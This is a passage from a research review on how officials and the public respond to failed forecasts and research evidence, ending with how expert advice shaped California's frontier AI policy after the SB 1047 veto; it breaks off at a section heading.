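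In May 2024 Briscese and List surveyed 143 people who were about to attend a conference for staff of state treasurers' offices. They described a pilot of the same trial, with 1,875 people in each group, and asked the officials to forecast the sign-ups, offering a chance of a $25 voucher for a close guess. On average the officials predicted that 5% of the group offered nothing, or about 94 people, would open an account, but only one person did. Half the officials, chosen at random, then saw the pilot's results.

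The officials who had seen the results believed them, and expected the best offer in the larger trial to raise sign-ups by about one percentage point. Officials who hadn't seen the results expected about 20 points. The two groups also divided an imaginary $100,000 differently.

| Use of the money | Officials who hadn't seen the results | Officials who had |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of a different idea | 21% | 31% |
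| Same trial on different people | 30% | 23% |
| Same trial on a larger scale | 19% | 13% |
| Existing programmes | 30% | 33% |

The officials' response looks sensible. They moved money from a failed idea to testing others, and the small rise for existing programmes could easily be due to chance.

Briscese and List nevertheless conclude that the disappointment reduced officials' demand for experiments. They didn't rely on the budget answers alone, because people taking a survey about experiments may want to please the experimenters. They also asked officials how likely they were to join a meeting about a research partnership between states and universities. The average answer was 60% among those who had seen the results and 67% among the others. Finally, they recorded who clicked on links to teaching material about experiments, and 4% of those who had seen the results did, compared with 11%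 of the others.

That is weak evidence. If the results had no effect on officials, differences at least this large would still turn up about 9% and 6% of the time. The gap in clicks is about five people. Saying you might attend a meeting is also almost as easy to fake as dividing up imaginary money. Briscese and List didn't preregister their analysis of the officials' survey, which they attribute to an oversight before the conference.

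The paper's survey never asked officials what they thought of experiments or researchers, although the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute states in its summary of the paper that the results led officials to question even the scientific approach in general. The survey did ask whether small incentives work in general. Officials who had seen the results were only slightly more likely to answer that they don't, and the difference could be due to chance. Officials whose own agencies used such incentives were the least willing to call them ineffective.

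A small shift in that general belief may have been about right. Briscese and List calculate how far one failed trial should move someone who was 90% sure that an incentive works. A trial with the usual statistical power misses a real effect 20% of the time, and it correctly finds no effect 95% of the time when there is none. After one failed trial, the probability that the incentive works is therefore (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.95), or about 65%.

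### Experiment aversion and distrust of researchers

Briscese and List call the officials' reaction *experiment aversion*, meaning less interest in further experiments after one gives an unwelcome result. An official who distrusts the researchers thinks the result may be wrong, whereas one who is averse to experiments may accept it completely but avoid another trial because it might show that a second programme of hers doesn't work. Both would skip the meeting, but proof that the researchers do careful work would win back only the first.

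The mistaken claim in this study also came from the officials, who had overestimated the kind of programme they run, while the researchers had promised nothing. So even if the aversion is real, it is evidence of how officials treat people who bring bad news, and only indirect evidence of how they treat people who have broken a promise.

Officials may have good reason to fear disappointing trial results. Briscese and List gave a similar survey to 1,200 Americans and asked them to imagine that the trial had taken place in their own state. About 59% supported using experiments to evaluate policies, and seeing the disappointing result hardly changed this. But people who saw it trusted the state treasurer's office less, rating it as less competent and less honest. The drop in perceived honesty is less certain than the drop in perceived competence, which holds up under stricter statistical tests.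 *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?* (Dur, Non and colleagues, 2024) also found broad support for such experiments among voters outside the United States.

Respondents also lowered their opinion of the governor's office, which had nothing to do with the trial. This spillover was between parts of a state government, not between scientists. Some respondents read a short explanation of why failed trials are useful. It repaired much of the damage to the treasurer's office's reputation for competence but didn't improve its reputation for honesty.

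Briscese and List (2026) have since registered a plan, under the same title as their first paper, for a survey of 100 to 300 state officials that should separate aversion from distrust. All the officials read about an experiment in which letters told employees how much their co-workers were saving for retirement. The letters had no effect. The officials guess the outcome, and then the survey software puts them into one of three groups:

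- One group learns nothing more.
- Another sees the results.
- The last sees the results along with reasons to believe them, such as the random design, the sample size and publication in a leading finance journal.

If officials lose interest in experiments because they doubt the study, giving them reasons to believe it should restore some of that interest. If they lose interest equally with and without those reasons, aversion is more likely the cause. The plan also includes a better measure of behaviour, in which each official divides 100 lottery tickets between two prizes, a free evaluation of one of her own programmes by University of Chicago researchers and a $1,000 donation to charity. Officials also report how much they fear press criticism, budget cuts and harm to their reputation if one of their programmes failed a test.

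The survey may be too small to distinguish distrust from aversion. Briscese and List estimate that they need about 290 officials for an 80% chance of detecting a change in the lottery choices as large as the one in the 2024 meeting question. With fewer, they could easily miss a difference between the two groups that see results, and so mistake distrust for aversion. They planned to recruit officials around a conference in June 2026, and no results seem to have appeared by early December.

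### When experts change their advice

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers study real reversals by scientists and health officials. Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021), in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, gave 300 Canadians and Americans passages about masks, children and other topics. One version stressed that the advice had changed, for example that officials first advised against masks and later recommended them. The other presented the advice as steady. The facts supported either emphasis for most of the topics, so the study tests the effect of reminding people about a reversal.

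Readers of the version about changes rated scientists 0.44 points lower for expertise and 0.36 points lower for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale. They rated health authorities 0.47 points lower for expertise. Canadians became less willing to download a contact-tracing app, but Americans didn't. People in both countries remained about as willing to be vaccinated.

In a larger study with 1,399 Americans, some people first read a message explaining that advice changes as evidence improves. Reminders of reversals lowered opinions of health authorities and willingness to follow advice only among people who hadn't read it. That is encouraging for advisers, who can give the same warning themselves, but the participants read the explanation minutes before the reminders, while an official might hear it years before a forecast fails.

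Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey, in *When guidance changes*, came closer to testing whether a discredited claim makes people ignore good evidence. In April 2020 they showed 1,900 Americans a projection of COVID-19 deaths from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. Some of them had first read reminders that President Trump had played down the virus. Those people changed their estimates less in response to the CDC's projection, even though the president had made the bad claim, and they reported less trust in the government. Gretton and colleagues point out that the reminders may instead have worked by showing Trump disagreeing with what people already believed, whether or not he later changed his position.

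*Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (Cornell University, 2020) describes five experiments that Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner of Cornell ran with over 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020. Support for using models to guide reopening fell by 13% among people who read a quotation from Andrew Cuomo, New York's Democratic governor, disparaging the models, and their support for science in general fell too. Criticism from Republicans had little effect, apparently because people expected it.

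Kreps and Kriner also found an incentive for forecasters to exaggerate. A message that emphasized the worst projections raised support for using the models by 21%, mostly among people who knew less about science, while messages that admitted uncertainty persuaded fewer people. But *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models* (Dolan, 2020) reports that trust in science tended to be lower when projections were reversed. Kriner therefore thinks alarming messages win support quickly and may lose it later. The experiments measured the rise in support, while the later loss is partly his inference because the surveys took place within two months.

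### Admitting uncertainty beforehand

An adviser could try to avoid broken promises by giving a range instead of a single figure, but she might worry that people will trust her less from the start. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this concern in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a trial on the BBC News website with 1,531.

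In their first experiment, some people read only that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The experiment also used figures on tigers in India and global warming, with similar results. Averaged over all three topics, on a seven-point scale:

| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
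|---|---|---|
| One figure | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and vague caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The vague caveat caused a large drop in trust in the number, while the small drop caused by the range could be chance. The caveat's harm to the writers' reputation is less certain, because it did not reappear in the second experiment. That experiment also included ranges half as wide and twice as wide, and people didn't find the wider ranges more uncertain. Stating a very wide range therefore gives an honest forecaster little extra protection unless she also explains what the width means.

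Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated a test of numeric ranges with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using the share of infected people in their seventies who needed hospital care. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the figure and left trust in its source unchanged. They then showed 2,309 British people COVID-19 deaths and found that ranges did little harm to trust, whether the deaths were current or projected. Saying that the figure was uncertain without giving a range did more harm.

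Some studies have found that expressing uncertainty reduces trust. Kerr and colleagues note that in Kreps and Kriner's research, people who saw a range of projected deaths expressed less trust in scientists generally than people who saw one number. Ratcliff et al. (2024), in *Framing COVID-19 Vaccine Preprint Research as Uncertain*, found that readers trusted scientists less when a news article hedged the scientists' vaccine findings. Average effects can also hide differences between people. A review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, cites research in which stating a range made 25–49% of people think the source more honest and competent, and 8–20% think it less so. Kerr and colleagues' samples are by far the largest, so numerical ranges probably reduce most audiences' trust in an adviser only slightly, and vague caveats reduce it more.

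All these experiments end before anyone learns the true figure. An adviser also needs to know whether people more readily forgive a wrong forecast when the forecaster gave a range instead of a single number, and van der Bles and Kerr did not test that.

### False alarms about tornadoes

Weather forecasters' claims fail much more often than technology developers' claims do, because about 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 onwards to test whether they did more harm in areas where a higher share of warnings had been false alarms. A one-standard-deviation rise in that share was associated with 12–29% more deaths, other things being equal. The likely reason is that people who have heard many false alarms are slower to take shelter.

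This evidence is valuable because it measures deaths rather than survey answers. But Simmons and Sutter couldn't assign false alarms to areas at random, so something else about those areas may explain part of the difference. They also couldn't observe whether people ignored the warnings.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. Neither the actual share of tornado warnings in a county that were false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they took shelter. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they are, and their estimates of the false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. Oddly, people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to say they protected themselves. Other survey research has found that the actual rate does predict how people respond, so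 the question remains open.

If people don't notice most false alarms, this may be why some studies find no loss of trust. It also suggests that a little-known failure in a grant report harms trust less than a famous one. But officials who have to pay for a failure will probably notice it more than residents notice a warning on the radio.

### Who has been tested

The chain from a failed claim to an ignored adviser has several links, and experimenters have tested them unevenly.

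| Link | Members of the public | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| A failure or reversal lowers trust in the source | Yes, modestly, in the short term (Gretton and colleagues) | Not tested |
| Others lose trust too | Yes, from a president to his government and from a state agency to a governor (Rafkin and colleagues; Briscese and List) | Not tested |
| People respond less to the next piece of evidence | Yes, for projected deaths (Rafkin and colleagues) | Only a weak sign that they want fewer experiments (Briscese and List) |
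| An official rejects an adviser's evidence in a real decision | Does not apply | Not tested |

Nobody has measured whether developers' failed claims make officials less willing to listen to researchers, which is the effect that matters most for policy. Historical cases offer some evidence, but they have no comparison group. It is also uncertain how well results from the public apply to officials. Officials usually have staff who can tell a developer from an independent adviser, which should reduce the spillover of distrust. But unlike online respondents, officials also have reputations to protect, which could increase it.

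### Wearing down trust in science as a whole

Some scholars argue that repeated broken promises gradually reduce trust in all of science, even if no single failure does much. Master and Resnik examined this claim for biotechnology in *Hype and Public Trust in Science* (2013). Many scholars had asserted that hype reduces trust when the expected products don't arrive, but they found that little was known about whether it does, and concluded that such arguments needed to be more nuanced.

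Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, compares science to metal under a steady load, which can look sound for years while small cracks grow inside it and then break suddenly. Overpromising in grant applications is one source of the cracks. When he asked funding agencies how many projects had failed to achieve the breakthroughs in their proposals, they answered "none" or said they don't provide the information. Researchers, universities and agencies all gain by reporting success.

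The data support parts of this account. Sobkowicz cites research showing that scientists overestimate what their projects will achieve, and an effort to repeat 97 psychology findings that succeeded with only 36. But he has no data connecting these failures to a loss of trust, and he notes that people in wealthy democracies still trust research quite highly. He doesn't claim to know whether science is near collapse, and writes that the warning signs needed to judge this do not yet exist. His evidence also raises a difficulty, because if agencies hide nearly all failures, the public can hardly have lost trust over them yet.

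The pandemic was a harder test of the argument because experts publicly changed their advice for months. *Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased* reports a survey in which 33% of 2,035 people said their trust in scientists had risen since the pandemic began, 7% said it had fallen and 60% reported no change. The gap between the most and least trusting also widened. These percentages depend on people's recollections of their own opinions, but the German surveys described in *An anchor in troubled times* do not. In those surveys, trust in science rose sharply after the outbreak and partly fell back by November 2020, but remained higher than in September 2019.

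## Experiments on when officials use research

Broken promises can reduce researchers' influence over policy only if researchers had influence, and Carol Weiss doubted that they had much of it directly. Economists and political scientists have tested how mayors, congressional staff and city departments respond to research that nobody has discredited. These officials mostly wanted evidence and changed their minds when they saw it. They acted on it much less often, and the strength of the evidence was a weak predictor of when they did.

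### What mayors would pay for a finding

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) report two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors there control schools, clinics and some local taxes, and can change a good deal on their own authority.

The first experiment involved 764 officials, about half of them mayors, who used tablets at conferences in 2017 and 2018. It concerned programmes that help very young children develop, and it went as follows:

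1. The official estimated how much such a programme would raise children's test scores in his or her own municipality.
2. The official received 100 tickets in a lottery for a free trip to the United States and could spend some of them on the result of one real study. The tablet showed only where the study took place and how many children took part.
3. The official named the highest price he or she would pay, and the tablet drew a price at random. If the drawn price was no higher than the named one, the official paid the drawn price and saw the result. Bidding too high or too low brought no advantage, because the bid didn't set the price.
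4. Officials who saw the result gave a new estimate.

The average bid was 45 tickets, worth about $36 judging by the gift card amounts some participants would accept instead. That is less than 1% of a mayor's monthly pay. Nearly everyone bid something. Officials bid 9% more for studies with large samples, but no more for studies from Colombia and Jamaica than for those from the United States.

On average, the officials had expected a gain of 0.42 standard deviations, about twice what an extra year of high school adds in Brazil. After seeing a study's result, they gave it about one-third of the weight and their earlier view two-thirds. A mayor who expected 0.4 and then read about a study that found 0.1 would lower the estimate to 0.3.

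The officials paid too little attention to the size of a study. Under simple assumptions, the ratio of the weight on the study to the weight on the earlier view should rise in proportion to the number of children. Suppose one-third is the right weight for the Jamaican study of 130 children, which makes the ratio 0.5. The Colombian study had 1,420 children, about 11 times as many, so its ratio should be about 5.5, a weight of 85%. The officials' ratio rose by a factor of only 1.8, which from the same starting point gives a weight of 47%. Hjort and colleagues can't tell whether the officials trusted the small study too much or the large one too little.

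Officials varied widely around these averages. About 28% didn't change their estimates at all, and 15% moved away from the study's result. Some of this is due to rounding, since officials could answer only in steps of 0.1. The experiment also measured beliefs within minutes of showing officials the result, when they may have wanted to please the researchers.

### Good news and bad news

An official who gives good news more weight than bad will keep believing in a disappointing programme for longer than the evidence justifies. Eva Vivalt of the University of Toronto and Aidan Coville of the World Bank tested for this bias in *How Do Policymakers Update* (2023). They described development programmes to 400 people, including government officials, development bank staff and researchers, and asked them to assign probabilities to a range of possible effects. They then showed each person a result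 and asked again, randomly varying the size of the effect and its margin of error.

Participants gave more weight to results that were better than they had expected than to results that were worse. They also gave too much weight to results with wide margins of error and too little to precise ones. In *The Evidence-to-Policy Pipeline*, a 2025 presentation, Vivalt estimated that these biases together led people to overestimate how well a programme worked by 10%. Participants were also overconfident, as the ranges in which they expected to find the true effect were 31% narrower than Bayes' rule implies. Researchers had the same biases as officials.

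Hjort and colleagues looked for the same optimism among Brazilian officials and didn't find it. Their test was less sensitive because they asked for a single estimate instead of a spread of probabilities, and it was especially imprecise for large studies. The participants also differed, as many of Vivalt and Coville's were attending workshops on evaluation. Officials may therefore forgive disappointing results too easily or may treat them fairly, but neither experiment suggests that they overreact. Both experiments tested reactions to bad news about a programme, not about a person who had promised something better.

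### From a belief to a letter

Hjort and colleagues' second experiment tested whether research changes what governments do. In late 2016, 1,818 mayors about to begin four-year terms attended a convention. The researchers randomly chose 881 of them to invite to a 45-minute session, where a presenter described studies of letters that remind people to pay their taxes. In Peru, for example, a simple reminder raised payment by 10%, and one that added that most people pay on time raised it by 20%.

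About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had received invitations phoned mayors and tax officials to ask whether their municipality sent reminders. In the group without invitations, 32% of municipalities sent them. A mayor's attendance made a municipality about 10 percentage points more likely to send them.

Mayors who chose to attend were probably already keener on collecting taxes, so Hjort and colleagues compared everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't. They found a gap of roughly four points and attributed all of it to the 38% who came. The resulting estimate of 10 points has a wide margin of error, from about zero to 21 points.

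Mayors who attended, and the tax officials who worked for them, also guessed the effect of the letters more accurately than others did, which suggests that they had absorbed the research. But a third of municipalities already sent reminders, and the session may have prompted others just by reminding them of the idea. Hjort and colleagues accept that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. The letters are also cheap, easy to send and politically harmless, and they bring in money. Few of the technologies that developers promote to governments have all these advantages.

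### Introducing researchers to Congress

The Brazilian session lasted less than an hour. A more ambitious trial tried to build working relationships between researchers and the US Congress. Crowley, Scott and colleagues, in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, randomly assigned 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers either to a programme called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration or to a lighter alternative. The programme dealt with policy on children and families and had three stages:

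1. Programme staff met people from each office and asked what they were working on and what they needed to know.
2. The staff recruited researchers with matching expertise and trained them in how Congress works, including the rules on lobbying.
3. The staff arranged meetings between the office and a small team of these researchers, who could then supply briefings, fact sheets or comments on draft bills.

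Offices in the comparison group received publicly available research materials. Over the next six months, offices in the two groups were about equally likely to introduce bills on children and families. But 23% more offices in the programme than in the comparison group introduced such a bill containing language about research.

When surveyed, staff in the programme's offices rated research 7% more highly as a way to understand an issue, but no more highly as a direct guide to decisions or as support for a position already taken. The programme therefore seems to have strengthened the second of Weiss's three kinds of use, in which research changes how people see a problem.

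The result for bills is less impressive than it sounds, because Crowley and colleagues counted calls for new studies as research language alongside references to existing findings, and a legislator can call for a study to put off a decision. They also looked at bills that members introduced, most of which never become law, and they were evaluating their own programme. Still, congressional staff seem to want this kind of help. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes an earlier pilot in which the organisers matched researchers with ten offices, which made 79 requests for evidence.

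The programme also kept researchers involved in policy work, while those in the comparison group did less of it over time. Many of the researchers were worried at the start about how the federal government was using science. If researchers stop offering advice because they expect a hostile reception, officials may lose touch with people they trust as much as before.

Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) tested a cheaper approach in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*. During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, they arranged for researchers to email short fact sheets to 3,034 state legislators on health committees, and sent nothing to another 1,016. Each legislator in the first group was sent up to 75 emails. Those who received the emails wrote 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that used the language of research. This shows that they noticed the emails, but legislators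 who quote research in a post may only be defending views they already held.

### Trials that cities ran and then forgot

If weak evidence or distant researchers were the main obstacle to using research, a government should readily adopt a policy that it has tested itself. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies psychology to public services. Most of the trials tested the wording of letters or emails, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid traffic fine. City staff helped design the messages, and lawyers and managers approved them. In 2021 the researchers asked each department whether it had since used any of the tested versions.

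Departments had done so after only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%.

| Type of trial | Trials | Adopted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No effect or a negative one | 16 | 4 (25%) |
| Positive effect that could be chance | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 33 | 10 (30%) |
| Tested a new letter or email | 52 | 6 (12%) |
| Changed a letter or email the city already sent | 21 | 14 (67%) |

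DellaVigna and colleagues found that cities were hardly more likely to keep a message that worked than one that didn't. The 118 researchers and practitioners they surveyed had expected evidence to matter much more, predicting that cities would adopt 47% of the clearly successful messages. They had also expected cities to be only 11 percentage points more likely to adopt changes to existing letters, when the real gap was 55 points.

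The 73 trials are too few to show that evidence made no difference. Given the numbers in the table, clearly successful messages could have had a true advantage of as much as 25 points over the rest. Cities also adopted 38% of the messages in the top third by size of effect and 17% of those in the bottom third, though that difference could be chance too. An existing letter clearly mattered far more than the evidence plausibly could have.

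DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the importance of existing letters to inertia. A city that already sends a letter has a person, a budget and a date for sending it, so it only has to change the words. When the trial had created a new letter, nobody had the job of sending it again, and cities that didn't adopt the new version usually sent nothing at all. The gap in adoption was just as wide for emails, so printing and postage can't be the reason. It also appeared between trials within the same city, so the reason can't be that better-run cities both send more letters and learn more from trials.

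The city staff gave a similar account. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked what would help them adopt successful messages, staff ranked priority from their leaders first and put stronger evidence and reminders among the least helpful. They hadn't forgotten the results either, since 14 of the 15 staff who mentioned them years later had them right. If cities had adopted every message that worked, the targeted outcomes, such as payment of bills, would have improved by 2.7 percentage points on average, but the actual improvement was about 0.9 points.

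To an outsider, a city that drops a successful policy looks much like one that has stopped trusting its researchers. Here the officials knew the results and had worked with the people who produced them, but in most cases they still did not act on them.

DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found that the session on tax letters seemed to have more effect in municipalities that already sent taxpayers some kind of communication. They note that another model could explain the same pattern.

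### Evaluations and national budgets

Governments might look harder at evidence when they spend large sums than when they send letters. Conditional cash transfers, which pay poor families who keep their children in school or take them to clinics, are a good test of this. Researchers have evaluated them heavily, and supporters of evidence-based policy often cite them as its great success.

Rao (2024), in *Program Evaluations and Policy Spending*, matched 128 evaluations of such programmes in Latin America and the Caribbean, from 2000 to 2015, with what governments then spent on the same programmes. She found almost no relationship. Spending rose by only $1.65 million more after a positive and statistically significant evaluation than after one that found no effect, a difference of less than 1% of the average yearly change in spending.

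She then tried several ways in which governments might be using the evidence after all:

- *Surprise.* An evaluation that only confirms what everybody thinks should change nothing. Rao estimated what officials in each country could have believed from earlier studies, and measured how far each new result departed from it. Surprisingly good results didn't lead to larger increases, and surprisingly bad ones didn't lead to larger cuts.
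- *Accumulated evidence.* A careful government might wait for many studies to agree. Countries with stronger evidence overall did not spend more.
- *Better studies.* Randomised trials and papers in leading journals had no more influence than others.
- *Awareness.* The relationship was also absent for evaluations that researchers carried out with the government, so ignorance of the results is an unlikely explanation.

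Better results went with larger increases in spending only when they came out within four years of the period they measured. The link was strongest where the same party was in power at both times, possibly because a government gains more from expanding its own successful programme than its predecessor's.

The finding about speed is less certain than the main result, because Rao looked at several types of evaluation and quick ones were the only type that mattered. Governments also didn't publish quick evaluations at random. The main result is itself a correlation, and Rao acknowledges that some other process might be cancelling out the effects of the evidence. But the main result does fit the findings from American cities, where officials also changed little after seeing good results.

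### What officials look for in a study

Officials who ignore statistical strength may be weighing other factors. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2025), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked 156 government officials and development staff to choose between pairs of imaginary programmes for raising school enrolment. The programmes differed in their estimated effect and its margin of error, the method and location of the study, and whether a local expert recommended them.

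Government officials would accept an effect 5.0 percentage points smaller if a local expert backed the programme. For example, they might prefer a programme expected to raise enrolment by six points with a local expert's support to one expected to raise it by ten points without it. They would choose a programme with evidence from another region over one with local evidence only if its effect was 5.8 points larger. The 5.0 and 5.8 estimates each have a margin of error of nearly six points either way, so their exact sizes are very uncertain. Development-bank staff cared less than officials about the local expert's support and more about precise estimates.

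*Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers* (Nakajima, 2021) found that education officials in American states and school districts preferred studies with more pupils, more sites and pupils like their own, but did not prefer experiments to observational studies. Nakajima also asked them to predict the effect of charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, on pupils' mathematics scores. They changed their predictions more after seeing researchers' findings than after seeing other officials' guesses. Six weeks later, they still gave the research nearly 20% of the weight in their predictions. The effect was large and lasting only among those who had also read a short, plain explanation of the researchers' methods.

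Agreement between studies may also persuade officials. In *Learning about Cumulative Learning*, Nellis, Dunning and colleagues describe an event in Washington where people who work on democracy programmes heard the results of single studies and of several studies combined. Nearly all the studies showed that telling voters about politicians' records had little effect on how they voted. According to Nakajima, the practitioners were more likely to change their beliefs after hearing results from several places than from one.

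*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026), from the People Lab at Harvard, is the largest study of officials' preferences. The researchers emailed 227,721 employees of American cities and counties, and 1,713 took part. Each participant saw four pairs of invented programmes for reducing evictions, youth crime or staff burnout, with up to 15 facts about each programme, and said which one in each pair they would recommend. The researchers varied the facts at random to measure how much each one affected the recommendations.

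The size of a programme's effect influenced officials' recommendations by far the most. They were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with none, and how researchers had measured the effect hardly mattered. The wording of the result also mattered a good deal. If a programme cuts a city's eviction rate from 6% to 4.5%, a researcher can truthfully report a fall of 1.5 percentage points, half a standard deviation or 25%. Officials were more than 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme when they saw a large effect as a percentage change, like the 25% in this example.

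Spohn and colleagues then used GPT-4o, an AI model, to check which facts 15,995 research documents reported. The comparison is rough because the model can misread a document, but the mismatch is large.

| Fact about the programme | Rise in the chance of a recommendation | Documents that report such facts |
|---|---|---|
| Local politics favour it, not oppose it | 8.9 points | Under 12% |
| Low cost instead of high | 5.7 points | About 30% |
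| Result statistically significant, not insignificant | 4.2 points | 49% |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | 3.2 points | 72% |
| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | 2.2 points, could be chance | About 88% |

Officials were also 5.4 points more likely to recommend a programme that fitted their existing staff, budgets and services, which matches what the American cities did in practice. The survey's weakness is its response rate of 0.7%. Respondents were more educated and more Democratic than local government staff in general, and only 2.5% of them held elected office. They were also choosing for an imaginary city, with nothing at stake.

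Spohn and colleagues also found that officials who saw a large effect rated the study behind it as more trustworthy, even though the study was otherwise the same. A developer who claims a huge benefit on thin evidence may therefore look more reliable than a careful adviser who reports a modest one, at least until the official discovers the exaggeration.

At least one experiment found that officials respond to the quality of evidence. In Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases*, Bergan, Amakoh and colleagues describe a test with 232 elected local officials in the United States. Some read strong evidence from several large studies on policies such as rent control and cash assistance, while others read weak evidence from one small study or an anecdote. Strong evidence raised support for the policies by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence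 barely changed it.

The two results may be compatible. In the Harvard survey, an official had to notice one line about method among 15 and know why a randomised experiment is better than a focus group. It is easier to see that several large studies are better than a story in the local news. Elected officials may also differ from the staff who made up most of the Harvard sample.

### Conditions that favour use

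Nearly all of this work concerns social programmes, for which a government can try a policy on a few thousand people before adopting it. An official who must decide whether to fund an unbuilt machine, or regulate a future one, often has nothing to go on but a forecast. She may depend more on trust in the forecaster than a mayor does who can send out some letters and count the payments. Within that limit, the studies support five conditions, some much better than others:

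- *Fit with current practice* has the strongest support. DellaVigna and colleagues found that cities were over five times as likely to keep a tested message if they had already been sending an earlier version of it.
- *Existing contacts* help to get research into the conversation, as Crowley and colleagues' trial in Congress showed. In the American cities, departments adopted 33% of tested messages if the staff member who had worked on the trial was still there and 19% if not, though that gap could be chance.
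- *Timing* is the only feature of an evaluation that Rao could link to national spending, and the link may partly reflect which party was in power.
- *Cost information* influenced the local officials in Spohn and colleagues' survey, and most research documents leave it out. Nobody in these studies tested whether adding it changes a real decision.
- *Size of study* mattered to Hjort and colleagues' mayors, who bid more for large studies and gave them more weight, and to Nakajima's education officials. It made little difference in Spohn and colleagues' survey.

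## How expert evidence reached US rules on AI, 2024–2026

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced AI, writing that such rules had to rest on science. He also enlisted researchers to advise the state, and exactly a year later he signed a law that cites their report. This was a partial success for the researchers, in a field where many governments ignore evidence they already have. The law adopted their advice on disclosure but left out most of their advice on checking what companies disclose.

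### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models, defined by the cost and amount of computing used to train them, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Developers would also have had to be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would have placed duties on companies that supply computing power and created a state board to oversee the field. The state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, according to Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory. In August, on the industry's advice, Wiener removed a proposed new agency and the penalty for perjury. The final version passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

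Well-known researchers took opposite sides on California's SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, supported the bill. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters* listed Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, among its critics. Much of the dispute was about whether anyone had shown that the danger existed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a letter to Newsom from Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Senator Scott Wiener's office replied after the veto that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill, and rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. Officials could not settle the dispute by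 counting the well-known researchers on each side, or by looking for past disasters, since the bill aimed to prevent the first one.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but insisted that a state law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". His most specific objection was that the bill singled out models by size. He argued that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, while a large model would face strict rules even when it did something trivial. More evidence of danger, such as research on biological weapons, would not have answered this objection.

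### What the researchers recommended

Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted a group of experts. Li, who had criticised the bill, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Outside reviewers of their draft included Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has argued that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are not meaningful.

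*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), whose final version came out in June 2025, took no position on any bill. Perhaps its most useful contribution was to widen what Newsom's phrase "empirical evidence" could mean. It counted simulations, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and comparisons with earlier industries as evidence, alongside harm that has already happened. It pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode.

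Bommasani and colleagues compared AI with the internet, tobacco and energy. Early technical choices about the internet proved hard to reverse. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and oil companies knew more about climate change than they told the public. Bommasani and colleagues said they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives. They concluded that governments should draw on companies' expertise and have outsiders check their claims, an approach they called "trust but verify".

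They also listed what had changed since the veto, and most of it came from the companies. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Google had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed its early-warning level for help with serious cyberattacks. Officials should treat these claims with the same care as other developers' claims about capability. A company has an obvious reason to play down its product's dangers, which makes an admission more believable, but a warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability.

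Some of the report's caution about AI's abilities soon became outdated. According to the report, most experts agreed that models could not independently carry out research or programming projects lasting several days. By November 2026, METR's time horizon for the best models had passed three working days.

### What reached the statute

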